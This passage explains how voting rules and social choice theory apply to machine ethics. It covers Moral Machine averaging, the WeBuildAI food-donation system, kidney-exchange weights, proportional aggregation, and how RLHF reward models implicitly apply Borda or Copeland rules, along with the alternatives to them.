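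| One-off choice that could seriously harm a minority | Hard constraint, followed by a vote on what remains | Someone has to set the constraint, and it can overrule everyone |
| Repeated choices with lasting disagreement between groups | Proportional rule | A minority may still lose any particular decision |

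## Systems in which models of people vote

People cannot fill in a ballot every time a machine has to make a decision. A self-driving car may have a fraction of a second to decide, and a busy charity may have to place a hundred deliveries in a day. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative called virtual democracy, in which the designer fits a model to each person's answers to a set of example cases. For each new case, the models predict how those people would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

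In the supplies example, the agency would survey each of the 100 people once, asking a few dozen questions. When the next delivery arrived, the models would predict all 100 ballots within seconds. But the ballots would be only as accurate as the models, and because the same models vote on every delivery, a group that loses one vote may keep losing later ones.

### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system of this kind in four steps.

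They began with data from the Moral Machine website, which shows each visitor 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, a car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses which of two groups to sacrifice. The data cover 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. Each group is represented by 23 numbers: whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of character (such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog), and the total number of characters.

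Next, the researchers fitted a random-utility model to each person's choices, which gave them 1.3 million sets of 23 weights. In the third step, they averaged these into a single set, because evaluating 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency. In the fourth, the program scores the available options with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The car would use this procedure only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not determine what it should do.

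Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would collectively choose in a new dilemma, so the researchers could not check the finished system and tested parts of it instead. To test the fitting, they simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features and counted how often the fitted models and the known weights elected the same winner from five options. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

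The real task is harder than any of these simulations because each person's model has 23 weights and only about 14 answers to set them by, so many different sets of weights will usually fit the answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across so many people. In the simulation, doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the first figure from 84.3% to 89.3%. They also point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Each person's answers then help to fit everyone else's model, but neither this nor adding voters removes an error that most people share.

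The other test used the real data. In 3,000 dilemmas, the researchers compared the average model's choice with the winner of a Borda vote among the individual models, estimated by sampling. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how little averaging loses compared with voting. Both choices come from the same fitted models, so if those models are inaccurate, the average and the vote can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The agreement also isn't evidence that the choices are morally right. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that it is contentious to let gender and profession help decide who lives, and German law forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. The descriptions of the dilemmas also leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, which an engineer would want to know first.

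### Why the voting rule stops mattering

When the 100 people in the supplies example ranked the splits by their own gain, A won under plurality, B under the Borda count and C under instant runoff. Such disagreements largely disappear once the designer averages everyone into one model. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average score then wins or ties for first under any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule. Plurality and the Borda count meet these conditions, but the theorem does not cover instant runoff because it is not monotonic.

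For example, in the invented survey used earlier to fit weights, 60% of people preferred B to A and 70% preferred C to B. If one model with Gumbel noise describes everybody, it also predicts how common each full ranking will be. This table pairs each ranking that puts C above B with the ranking that results from swapping B and C.

| C above B | Share of ballots | B and C swapped | Share of ballots |
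|---|---:|---|---:|
| C, B, A | 35.0% | B, C, A | 19.4% |
| C, A, B | 23.3% | B, A, C | 5.6% |
| A, C, B | 11.7% | A, B, C | 5.0% |

In every row, the ranking that favours C is more common, so in Noothigattu and colleagues' terms, C *swap-dominates* B. To elect B and reject C on these ballots, a rule would have to favour B for its name, which neutrality rules out, or penalise C for its extra support, which monotonicity rules out. C also swap-dominates A.

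With a single model of this kind, the Borda count is also more consistent, because removing losing options never changes the winner. Ordinarily, adding a losing option can change the Borda winner, as the near-copies of C did.

This agreement comes from the averaging, not from the people. On the original supplies ballots, 45 people liked A most and 55 liked it least, because the three sites have conflicting interests. A single set of weights cannot represent that conflict because it treats all disagreement as random variation around one shared view. Averaging therefore removes the blocs, which cause most of the disagreement between voting rules. A designer who averages is still choosing a voting rule, and the properties of that rule need examining.

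### Food donations in Pittsburgh

With fewer voters and more time, a designer can keep the individual models and let them vote. The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of them got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building a recommendation system with the people involved.

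The researchers fitted 23 models: three for employees, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The descriptions included the driving time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last delivery. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the clients' race, gender or age.

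Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each feature. The researchers then showed them graphs of their written rules and their fitted model, without revealing which was which, and the cases on which the two disagreed. Ten people chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted people's answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the written rules, but one person's fitted model was right only 56% of the time.

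Some people chose between their models for reasons other than accuracy. One man picked the rules he had written, which matched 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case reactions. An employee found that the comparisons made her think about daily problems such as driving time, whereas her written rules put more weight on income and poverty. She chose the fitted model. Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast raises the same conflict between a person's principles and choices, but there a designer has to resolve it, whereas here the employee could do so herself.

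The models' votes are weighted by people's roles. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on role, and their suggestions averaged 46% for the charity's employees, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Each of the three employees therefore has about 15 votes in 100, five times as many as each recipient organisation. The people who eat the food have no votes, because the researchers had no contact details for them, thought these people knew too little about how the service worked, and relied on the recipient organisations to represent them.

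When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by Borda count in about five seconds. A dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients, with each one's score and average rank among each group of participants, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants wanted a person to make this choice, because dispatchers know things, such as which kitchen bakes peach pies, that the models' features don't include.

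Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices. The Gini index in the table measures inequality. It ranges from 0, if every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
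| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The models spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without lengthening the drives. But the comparison favours the models somewhat, because the simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers faced and did not let organisations turn deliveries away. By November 2019 the researchers had built the tool into the charity's software and planned to use it for live donations next.

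The models were useful before they made any decisions. Employees learned from them that some staff favoured large organisations and others mid-sized ones, and that volunteers minded driving less than staff had assumed. Participants generally thought the process was fair, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Why the Borda count tolerates wrong predictions

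Some of the same researchers asked which voting rules give the same result on predicted ballots as on people's true ones. Kahng and colleagues represent the prediction errors by the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a ranking σ for someone whose true ranking is σ\* is

*P*(σ | σ\*) = φᵈ / *Z*.

Here *d* is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this model, options next to each other in the true ranking often swap places, while options far apart almost never do.

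The Borda count is robust to prediction errors because swapping two neighbours on a ballot changes each one's score by only one point. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair changed order when the noise parameter φ was 0.3 or lower. At higher noise levels, reversals became less frequent very quickly as the gap between the scores widened.

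Rules based on head-to-head majorities are more fragile, because the same swap moves a whole vote from one option to the other. Suppose 100 voters rank ten options, with 55 placing X first and Y second, and 45 placing Y first and X last. X beats Y by 55 to 45. If the models swap neighbouring options 20% of the time, about 11 of the 55 predicted ballots will wrongly put Y above X, but hardly any of the other 45 will change. Y then wins by about 56 to 44, and this mistake becomes more certain with more voters. Kahng and colleagues prove that every rule that follows the majorities whenever they form no cycle can fail like this, including ranked pairs, which resists near-copies well.

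The Borda count gives Y 845 points and X 495 on the true ballots, and swapping a few adjacent candidates in the rankings changes these totals little. But X is the Condorcet winner, so anyone who thinks that a majority's first choice should win will think the Borda count consistently picks the wrong winner here. Its tolerance of errors is therefore a reason to prefer it only if its result on perfect ballots is acceptable.

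The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. Models that use the same list of features and the same formula may make the same mistakes, and no voting rule will correct those.

### One set of weights for kidney exchange

A designer can also fit a single model to everyone's answers instead of modeling each person separately. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their donors swap donors, and a program looks for the set of swaps that will give the most patients a kidney. Sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) broke the ties with a model fitted to public judgments.

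As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the method, 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared eight simplified types of patient. The researchers used the answers to give each type a weight, such that the chance of a random person preferring one type to another is proportional to the preferred type's weight. The program doesn't hold a vote, but picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that match the most patients.

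This is a cautious use of public opinion, because the weights can never reduce the number of transplants. Adding the weights is harder to justify, because fitted weights do not measure the value of treating a patient. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 36, 16 and 1. One set of swaps treats a patient of the first type and a patient of the third, for a total of 37, and another treats two of the second type, for a total of 32, so the program picks the first set. If the respondents had been more careless and the noise in their answers had doubled, the fitted weights would have been 6, 4 and 1. The totals would then have been 7 and 8, and the program would have picked the second set. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless call the study a compelling proof of concept.

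### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step in the Moral Machine system. They imagined a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights, and asked how often the average weights produce the minority's ranking on pairs of options that the two groups rank differently.

Suppose 60 of the agency's 100 people care only about the total gain and 40 care only about the lowest individual gain. If each person's weights are drawn as an arrow of the same length, the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart. The groups then disagree on half of all pairs, provided that the cases vary equally in every direction. The average arrow extends 0.6 units in the majority's direction and 0.4 in the minority's, so it is arctan(0.4/0.6), or 33.7 degrees, from the majority's arrow. The average weights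 match the minority's preference on 33.7/90, or about 37%, of the pairs on which the groups disagree.

That is only slightly less than its 40% share of the population. When the groups are θ degrees apart, the average lies

arctan(0.4 sin θ / (0.6 + 0.4 cos θ))

from the majority, and the minority's share falls as they move further apart.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on | Contested pairs the minority wins |
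|---:|---:|---:|
| 30° | 17% | 40% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two arrows point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, leaving a shorter arrow that points exactly in the majority's direction. Only the direction affects the choices, so they are the same as if the 40 people had not taken part.

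With these group sizes, the minority wins a contested pair whenever the difference between the two options is more than 1.5 times as large on the minority's scale as on the majority's. A utilitarian might defend this because adding up everyone's gains would give the same result if the scales measured how much people had at stake. But fitted weights also reflect how consistently people answer. If the minority's answers were half as noisy as the majority's, its arrow would be twice as long, and with the two arrows at 90 degrees it would win 59% of the contested pairs. Feffer and colleagues avoid this by giving every arrow the same length, but the Moral Machine system averages the fitted weights as they are.

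Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the 90-degree case, if the 60 people answer as though their weights pointed 42 degrees further away from the minority's, the average points in the same direction as their true weights, and they win every contested pair. Feffer and colleagues find that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. Sometimes there is no stable outcome because the groups keep having reasons to change their answers, but in every stable outcome they found, the majority always wins.

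Lee and colleagues thought such manipulation was virtually impossible in the food system, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions and nobody can tell which answers would help. Their argument is plausible for one person among 23, but weaker for a bloc that wants the same thing in every case.

Feffer and colleagues discuss a simple alternative, the random dictator, in which the program picks one person at random for each decision and follows that person's model. The minority then wins 40% of contested pairs on average, and nobody gains by giving false answers. But two patients with identical needs could get opposite decisions because the program happened to pick different people, which would be hard to explain to the patient who lost.

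### The angular mean

It is possible to give minorities a proportional share without a lottery. Baharav and colleagues replace the ordinary average with the *angular mean*. An ordinary average of equally long arrows points in the direction that minimises the squared straight-line distances to their tips, counting each group by its size. The angular mean minimises the squared angles instead. For two groups θ degrees apart, it lies at the angle *a* from the majority that minimises

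0.6*a*² + 0.4(θ − *a*)².

The minimum is at *a* = 0.4θ, so the minority wins 40% of contested pairs at every angle. When θ is 90 degrees, the mean lies 36 degrees from the majority's arrow. When θ is 150 degrees, it lies 60 degrees away, whereas ordinary averaging would put it only 38 degrees away.

With more than two groups, the guarantee is looser. Baharav and colleagues prove that a group making up a share α of the population will, in the long run, agree with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of all pairs. The proof shows that the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the group's arrow. If it were farther away, moving it around the circle to the group's other side would reduce the sum of the squared angles. The theorem requires cases that vary equally in every direction, but the rule remained proportional in simulations that violated this assumption.

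This standard is modest because it counts all pairs, including those on which everyone agrees. In the 90-degree example, ordinary averaging gives the minority the ranking it wants on 69% of all pairs, while the standard entitles it to 40%. Averaging falls below the standard only when the groups are very far apart, as at 150 degrees, where the figure is 38%.

The angular mean does not prevent exaggeration either. In the 90-degree case, a majority that shifts its reported weights by 60 degrees instead of 42 again wins every contested pair. The angular mean also has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for it, usually starting from the ordinary average. This is a minor drawback, since the search happens before the system makes any decisions.

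Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within every batch of decisions. For example, if the program ranks only two options and two groups want opposite rankings, one group must lose completely. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the number of options in a batch grows.

### How much the rule matters with real people

Baharav and colleagues compared several rules on models of 137 Moral Machine users, 404 participants in a kidney survey and 19 people from the food project. They then made the task harder by keeping only the two features in each data set that produced the widest spread of opinion. They tested the two averages, the Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda, which gives first place to the Borda winner, reduces the voting weight of the people who contributed most to that win, and repeats the process for each later place.

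The figure reported for each rule is how often the worst-served person agreed with the collective ranking, divided by how often that person was entitled to agree. A high figure can still mean little agreement, because one person among 404 is entitled to agree on only 0.25% of pairs. Dividing the figure by the number of people gives the share of pairs on which the worst-served person agreed.

| Data | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
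|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral Machine, all features | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Food, all features | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Kidney, all features | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Moral Machine, two features | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Food, two features | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Kidney, two features | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |

With all the features included, the rules are practically indistinguishable. The Moral Machine users' arrows were only 21 degrees apart on average. Even in the food and kidney data, where the average was about 60 degrees, the ordinary and angular means pointed within about one degree of each other. Opinions differed considerably but were scattered around a common direction rather than split into opposing camps. For populations like these, a designer can use the simpler average and put the effort into better questions.

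The rules give different results when opinion is polarised. The angular mean met everyone's entitlement in all three of the harder data sets, while the ordinary average failed to do so in two. But in the kidney data, the person the angular mean served worst agreed with its decision on fewer than one pair in a hundred. This kind of proportionality protects large groups but does little for someone whose views almost nobody shares.

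Proportional Sequential Borda did much better because it can compensate people who lose at the top of a ranking with options they prefer further down. This helps a charity with many donations to place, but not a car that must take a single action, because the rule's first choice is the Borda winner.

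## Ethical theories and voting rules in language models

A language model can write almost any answer to almost any question, so its developer cannot list the options and score their features, as the designers of the food and kidney systems did. Instead, developers describe the conduct they want in public documents and train the model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The documents raise the question of which moral theory, if any, a developer has adopted. Training on people's choices also applies a voting rule, often one that nobody deliberately chose.

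### What developers write down

In the late November 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic's central aim is for the model to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that handles real decisions with judgment, including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. It does not ask Claude to follow utilitarianism, Kant or any other single theory. The blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes passages where the company declines to "assume any particular account of ethics" and recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". Anthropic's reason is that humanity's moral knowledge is still developing. rickmossart would have liked firmer guidance for a system that already influences business and society.

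Calibrated uncertainty resembles the credences that MacAskill and colleagues use, except that Anthropic supplies neither the numbers nor a rule for combining the theories, so Claude has to weigh them case by case. When Anthropic introduced the constitution in January 2026, it said it gives reasons as well as instructions because a model that understands the reasons can apply them where no rule fits. More specific guidelines, such as those on medical advice, are never supposed to conflict with the constitution as a whole.

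The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, reads virtue ethics as the centre of Claude's constitution. That fits the document's stated aim, but Anthropic ranks one commitment, that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, above ethics in general.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" and argues that people need a clear public account of how increasingly capable systems should behave. This argument supports publishing rules but doesn't supply a moral theory from which to derive them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an earlier version as a five-level "deontological chain of command" with particular rules attached. The word "deontological" fits the document's form better than its foundations.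 A chain of command determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict, and a company could adopt one for Kantian, utilitarian or commercial reasons.

Neither document fully counts as explicit encoding. Anyone can read the text, but a trained network applies it, and nobody can trace how a sentence in the constitution leads to a particular answer.

The same is true when someone tells a model to apply a named theory, or trains it to, as *MoralReason* did with utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Naming the theory also leaves more undecided than it appears to. A model told to divide the supplies on utilitarian principles still has to decide whether the ninth unit does a person as much good as the first. Option A is best if it does, while option B is best if each proportional increase does equal good. Two models could therefore both follow the instruction and disagree, and a fluent explanation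 from either would not prove that it made its choice by the calculation it described.

### How comparisons become a Borda count

In the most common form of training on human choices, raters read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores each answer so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The formula is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which was also used in the kidney surveys. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

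This procedure treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. If the raters really disagree, fitting a single score to each answer combines their views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. The mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. An and Du point out that developers end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's values.

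The ideal conditions are that the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and that the reward model can score every answer independently of the rest. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and suppose training draws both answers in each pair at random from the same pool. The fitted scores *r* minimise the average, over all pairs, of

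−*P*(*y*, *z*) ln σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. Working this out for answer *y* gives

average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = average over *z* of *P*(*y*, *z*).

The right-hand side is how often *y* wins against a randomly drawn answer, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

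Suppose the 100 people in the supplies example compare the three splits, each pair equally often, and always choose the split that gives them more. The reward model's fitted scores are 0.545 for B, 0.068 for A and 0 for C, the same order as their Borda totals of 125, 90 and 85. A scores higher than C even though 55 of the 100 people prefer C to A.

Many developers simplify the data first, by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so C now ranks above A instead of below it.

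Later training can magnify small differences in score. If π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for changing. If the original model is equally likely to recommend A, B and C, then with β at 1 the trained model recommends B 45% of the time. With β at 10, it recommends B 99% of the time, and the views of people who preferred the other splits have almost disappeared from its answers.

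The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. This is useful if the developer wants a product to serve a very wide public, but critics complain that the rule rewards blandness.

The choice of rule matters much less when people mostly agree. If 90 of the 100 people ranked the three splits in the same order, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs would all put the same split first. Halpern and colleagues accept that the standard method has succeeded on tasks where people mostly agree. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues similarly regard the statistical approach as suitable when raters are making noisy estimates of one truth, such as whether a summary is accurate, but not when they have different values.

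### Overruling a unanimous preference

In practice, reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they rely on features that many answers share and cannot score each answer independently. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that the fitted model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This cannot happen with unrestricted scores, because the ranking then follows the Borda count, which respects unanimity.

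This invented example uses the same mechanism. Answers differ in length and amount of evidence. Eighty percent of raters score an answer by its length plus twice its evidence, while the other 20% want only short answers.

| Answer | Length | Evidence | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| J | 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 | 2.863 |
| K | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2.136 |
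| L | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | **1.068** |
| M | 0.99 | 1.01 | **3.01** | **−0.99** | 1.064 |

All the raters prefer M to L because M is slightly shorter and slightly better supported. But if they all compare all six pairs, the best-fitting weights are about 0.73 for length and 0.34 for evidence, which give L the higher reward. The weights depend mostly on the other five pairs, where the answers differ a lot and the raters split 80 to 20. Ranking L above M adds very little to the total error.

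The mistake matters even though L and M are so similar, because the model uses the same weights to score every later answer. For example, one new answer might have a length of 1 and evidence of 2, and another a length of 2 and evidence of 1. Everybody again prefers the shorter one, but the model scores it 1.41 and the longer one 1.80.

Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule for setting the weights can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's preference in each pair of answers. Their alternative first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then considers only the remaining rankings that a weighted sum can produce, and fills the places in order from first to last, each time choosing the answer with the most head-to-head wins that those rankings allow. This satisfies unanimity, and it follows the majority on every pair whenever a weighted sum can do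 so. They present the rule as a theoretical result and do not claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that using a more flexible reward model is not enough to guarantee unanimity. It can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its parameters. They also interpret the voters as written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, instead of people. Three principles will often agree unanimously, which many raters seldom do. Under this interpretation, a failure of unanimity means that an answer that is worse by every principle can earn a higher reward, which would be a serious fault in training based on a constitution.

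Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for weighted sums by changing the data. Their proof requires comparisons that cover every direction of difference evenly, with the same distance between the two answers in every pair. In the case above, this would mean adding pairs that differ in evidence but not in length, and pairs in which the answer with more evidence is shorter. The advice is practical because developers can choose which answers raters compare, although no real data set would meet the conditions exactly.

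Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the data unchanged and impose the axioms directly. They add an individual correction to each answer's weighted-sum score, and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the program drops some of them. New answers have no corrections, so a second version of the program also penalises the weighted sum itself for each pair it gets wrong. On a real data set of individual raters' preferences, this version produced about 16% fewer violations than ordinary fitting. The gain is modest, and the test used weighted sums rather than a full-sized reward model.

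### Near-copies in the training data

Language models often produce near-copies like those that distorted the Borda count in the supplies vote. A model asked the same question ten times may give one answer in eight different wordings and another answer in two.

Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies like these can shift the scores in standard reward training. They fix this by weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Eight wordings of one answer then share roughly the weight a single wording would have had. They prove that the weighted method is robust to near-copies if people's preferences change only gradually between similar answers. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the output of the standard method significantly more than that of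 the weighted one.

The weights depend on a numerical measure of similarity, which the developer has to choose. A crude measure may rate two answers as nearly identical when they differ only by the word "not" and so have opposite meanings.

### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons show how many people prefer option B to option A, but not how much each person has at stake. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much worse outcomes can be when this information is missing.

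In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. Someone who values answer *y* by *d* more than answer *z* chooses *y* with probability σ(η*d*), where η measures how decisively people choose. With η at 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the highest average value any available policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average value they could have had.

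Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20 of 100 people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With η at 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the strong preferences of the 20 offset the weak ones of the 80. The other answers tie with each other. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but if each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish it from the rest. With many answers to choose from, any method is very likely to pick one worth less than half as much.

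By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. The same limit applies with more comparisons per person to any method that avoids favouring answers which lose every head-to-head contest. The Borda count does worse. Its distortion is roughly η or more when η is large, and they can guarantee only that it is no higher than the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when η is 5.

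The penalty for moving away from the original model can greatly increase distortion. Suppose raters often compare each of two answers, *x* and *y*, with a popular third answer, but rarely compare *x* with *y*. Training fits the reward model mainly to the common comparisons, so it may rank *x* and *y* in the wrong order. If the original model almost never gives the popular answer, the penalty forces the trained model to choose between *x* and *y*, where the scores are least reliable. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their results also cover direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

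These worst-case results give developers a reason to check whether the answers that raters compare resemble the answers the model will give. They do not show how much value real systems lose.

Asking raters for slightly more information would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, if raters' preferences have a suitable structure, two comparisons from each rater instead of one can be enough to identify the kinds of rater and how common each is. The developer could then maximise total welfare, Nash welfare or any other welfare function. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

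### Lotteries over answers

A reward model has to put answers in order even when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose people rank three answers as follows:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---:|---|
| 40% | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 35% | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 25% | *c*, *a*, *b* |

Then 65% prefer *a* to *b*, 75% prefer *b* to *c*, and 60% prefer *c* to *a*. The Borda totals per 100 people are 105 for *a*, 110 for *b* and 85 for *c*. A reward model would therefore score *b* highest, although 65% of people prefer *a* to *b*.

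A *maximal lottery* avoids breaking the cycle by giving each answer a probability. Let *M*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. The margins here are 0.3 for *a* over *b*, 0.5 for *b* over *c*, and 0.2 for *c* over *a*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every answer *z*,

Σ *p*(*y*) *M*(*y*, *z*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all answers *y*. In other words, no fixed answer is more popular, on average, than an answer drawn from the lottery. In this cycle, the lottery has to break even against all three answers:

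−0.3*p*(*b*) + 0.2*p*(*c*) = 0 against *a*
0.3*p*(*a*) − 0.5*p*(*c*) = 0 against *b*
−0.2*p*(*a*) + 0.5*p*(*b*) = 0 against *c*

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, they are 0.5 for *a*, 0.2 for *b* and 0.3 for *c*. Although *b* beats *c* by the largest margin, *c* has a higher probability than *b* because *c* is the only answer that beats *a*, the most likely one.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery always picks it, so in the supplies example it gives B a probability of 1. The lottery is therefore much less favorable to minorities than its name suggests. An answer that 51% of people prefer to every alternative always wins, whereas under the random dictator someone from the other 49% would sometimes choose the answer.

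Exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are. Randomness is easier to defend here than in kidney allocation, because a chatbot can reasonably give different people different answers to a question that divides the public.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea of a maximal lottery to whole language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer one to the other. Two versions of the language model then play a game in which each is scored on how often people are predicted to prefer its answers to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy. A language model has too many possible answers to list them all and solve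 for the equilibrium directly, so training approaches it through self-play, with the model competing against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a short list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. If *U*(*y*) is the average value people place on answer *y*, they first show that the share who choose *y* over *z* exceeds one half by at most

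η (*U*(*y*)/4 − *kU*(*z*)), where *k* = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

At equilibrium, the model's answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model, including the one with the highest average value. The expression above therefore cannot be negative when *U*(*y*) is the equilibrium model's average and *U*(*z*) is the best model's. So the best model's average is at most 1/(4*k*) times the equilibrium model's, a factor equal to the lower limit on distortion. The guarantee holds for any original model, any strength of penalty, and any way of choosing the pairs raters see, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing.

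When η is 5, people are guaranteed at least 39% of the best possible average value, compared with 16% for the Borda count without a penalty. Both figures are for the worst case, and real results may be far better. The guarantee weakens as people become more decisive, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer, however slightly, reveals nothing about how strong that preference is.

The proof covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the developer has enough comparisons to know what people prefer. In practice, the preference model has to estimate preferences for prompts and answers that no rater has seen, and self-play only approximates the equilibrium. Several recent training methods use this kind of self-play, so the technique is practical. The welfare guarantee is harder to test because researchers can observe people's choices but not the values behind them.

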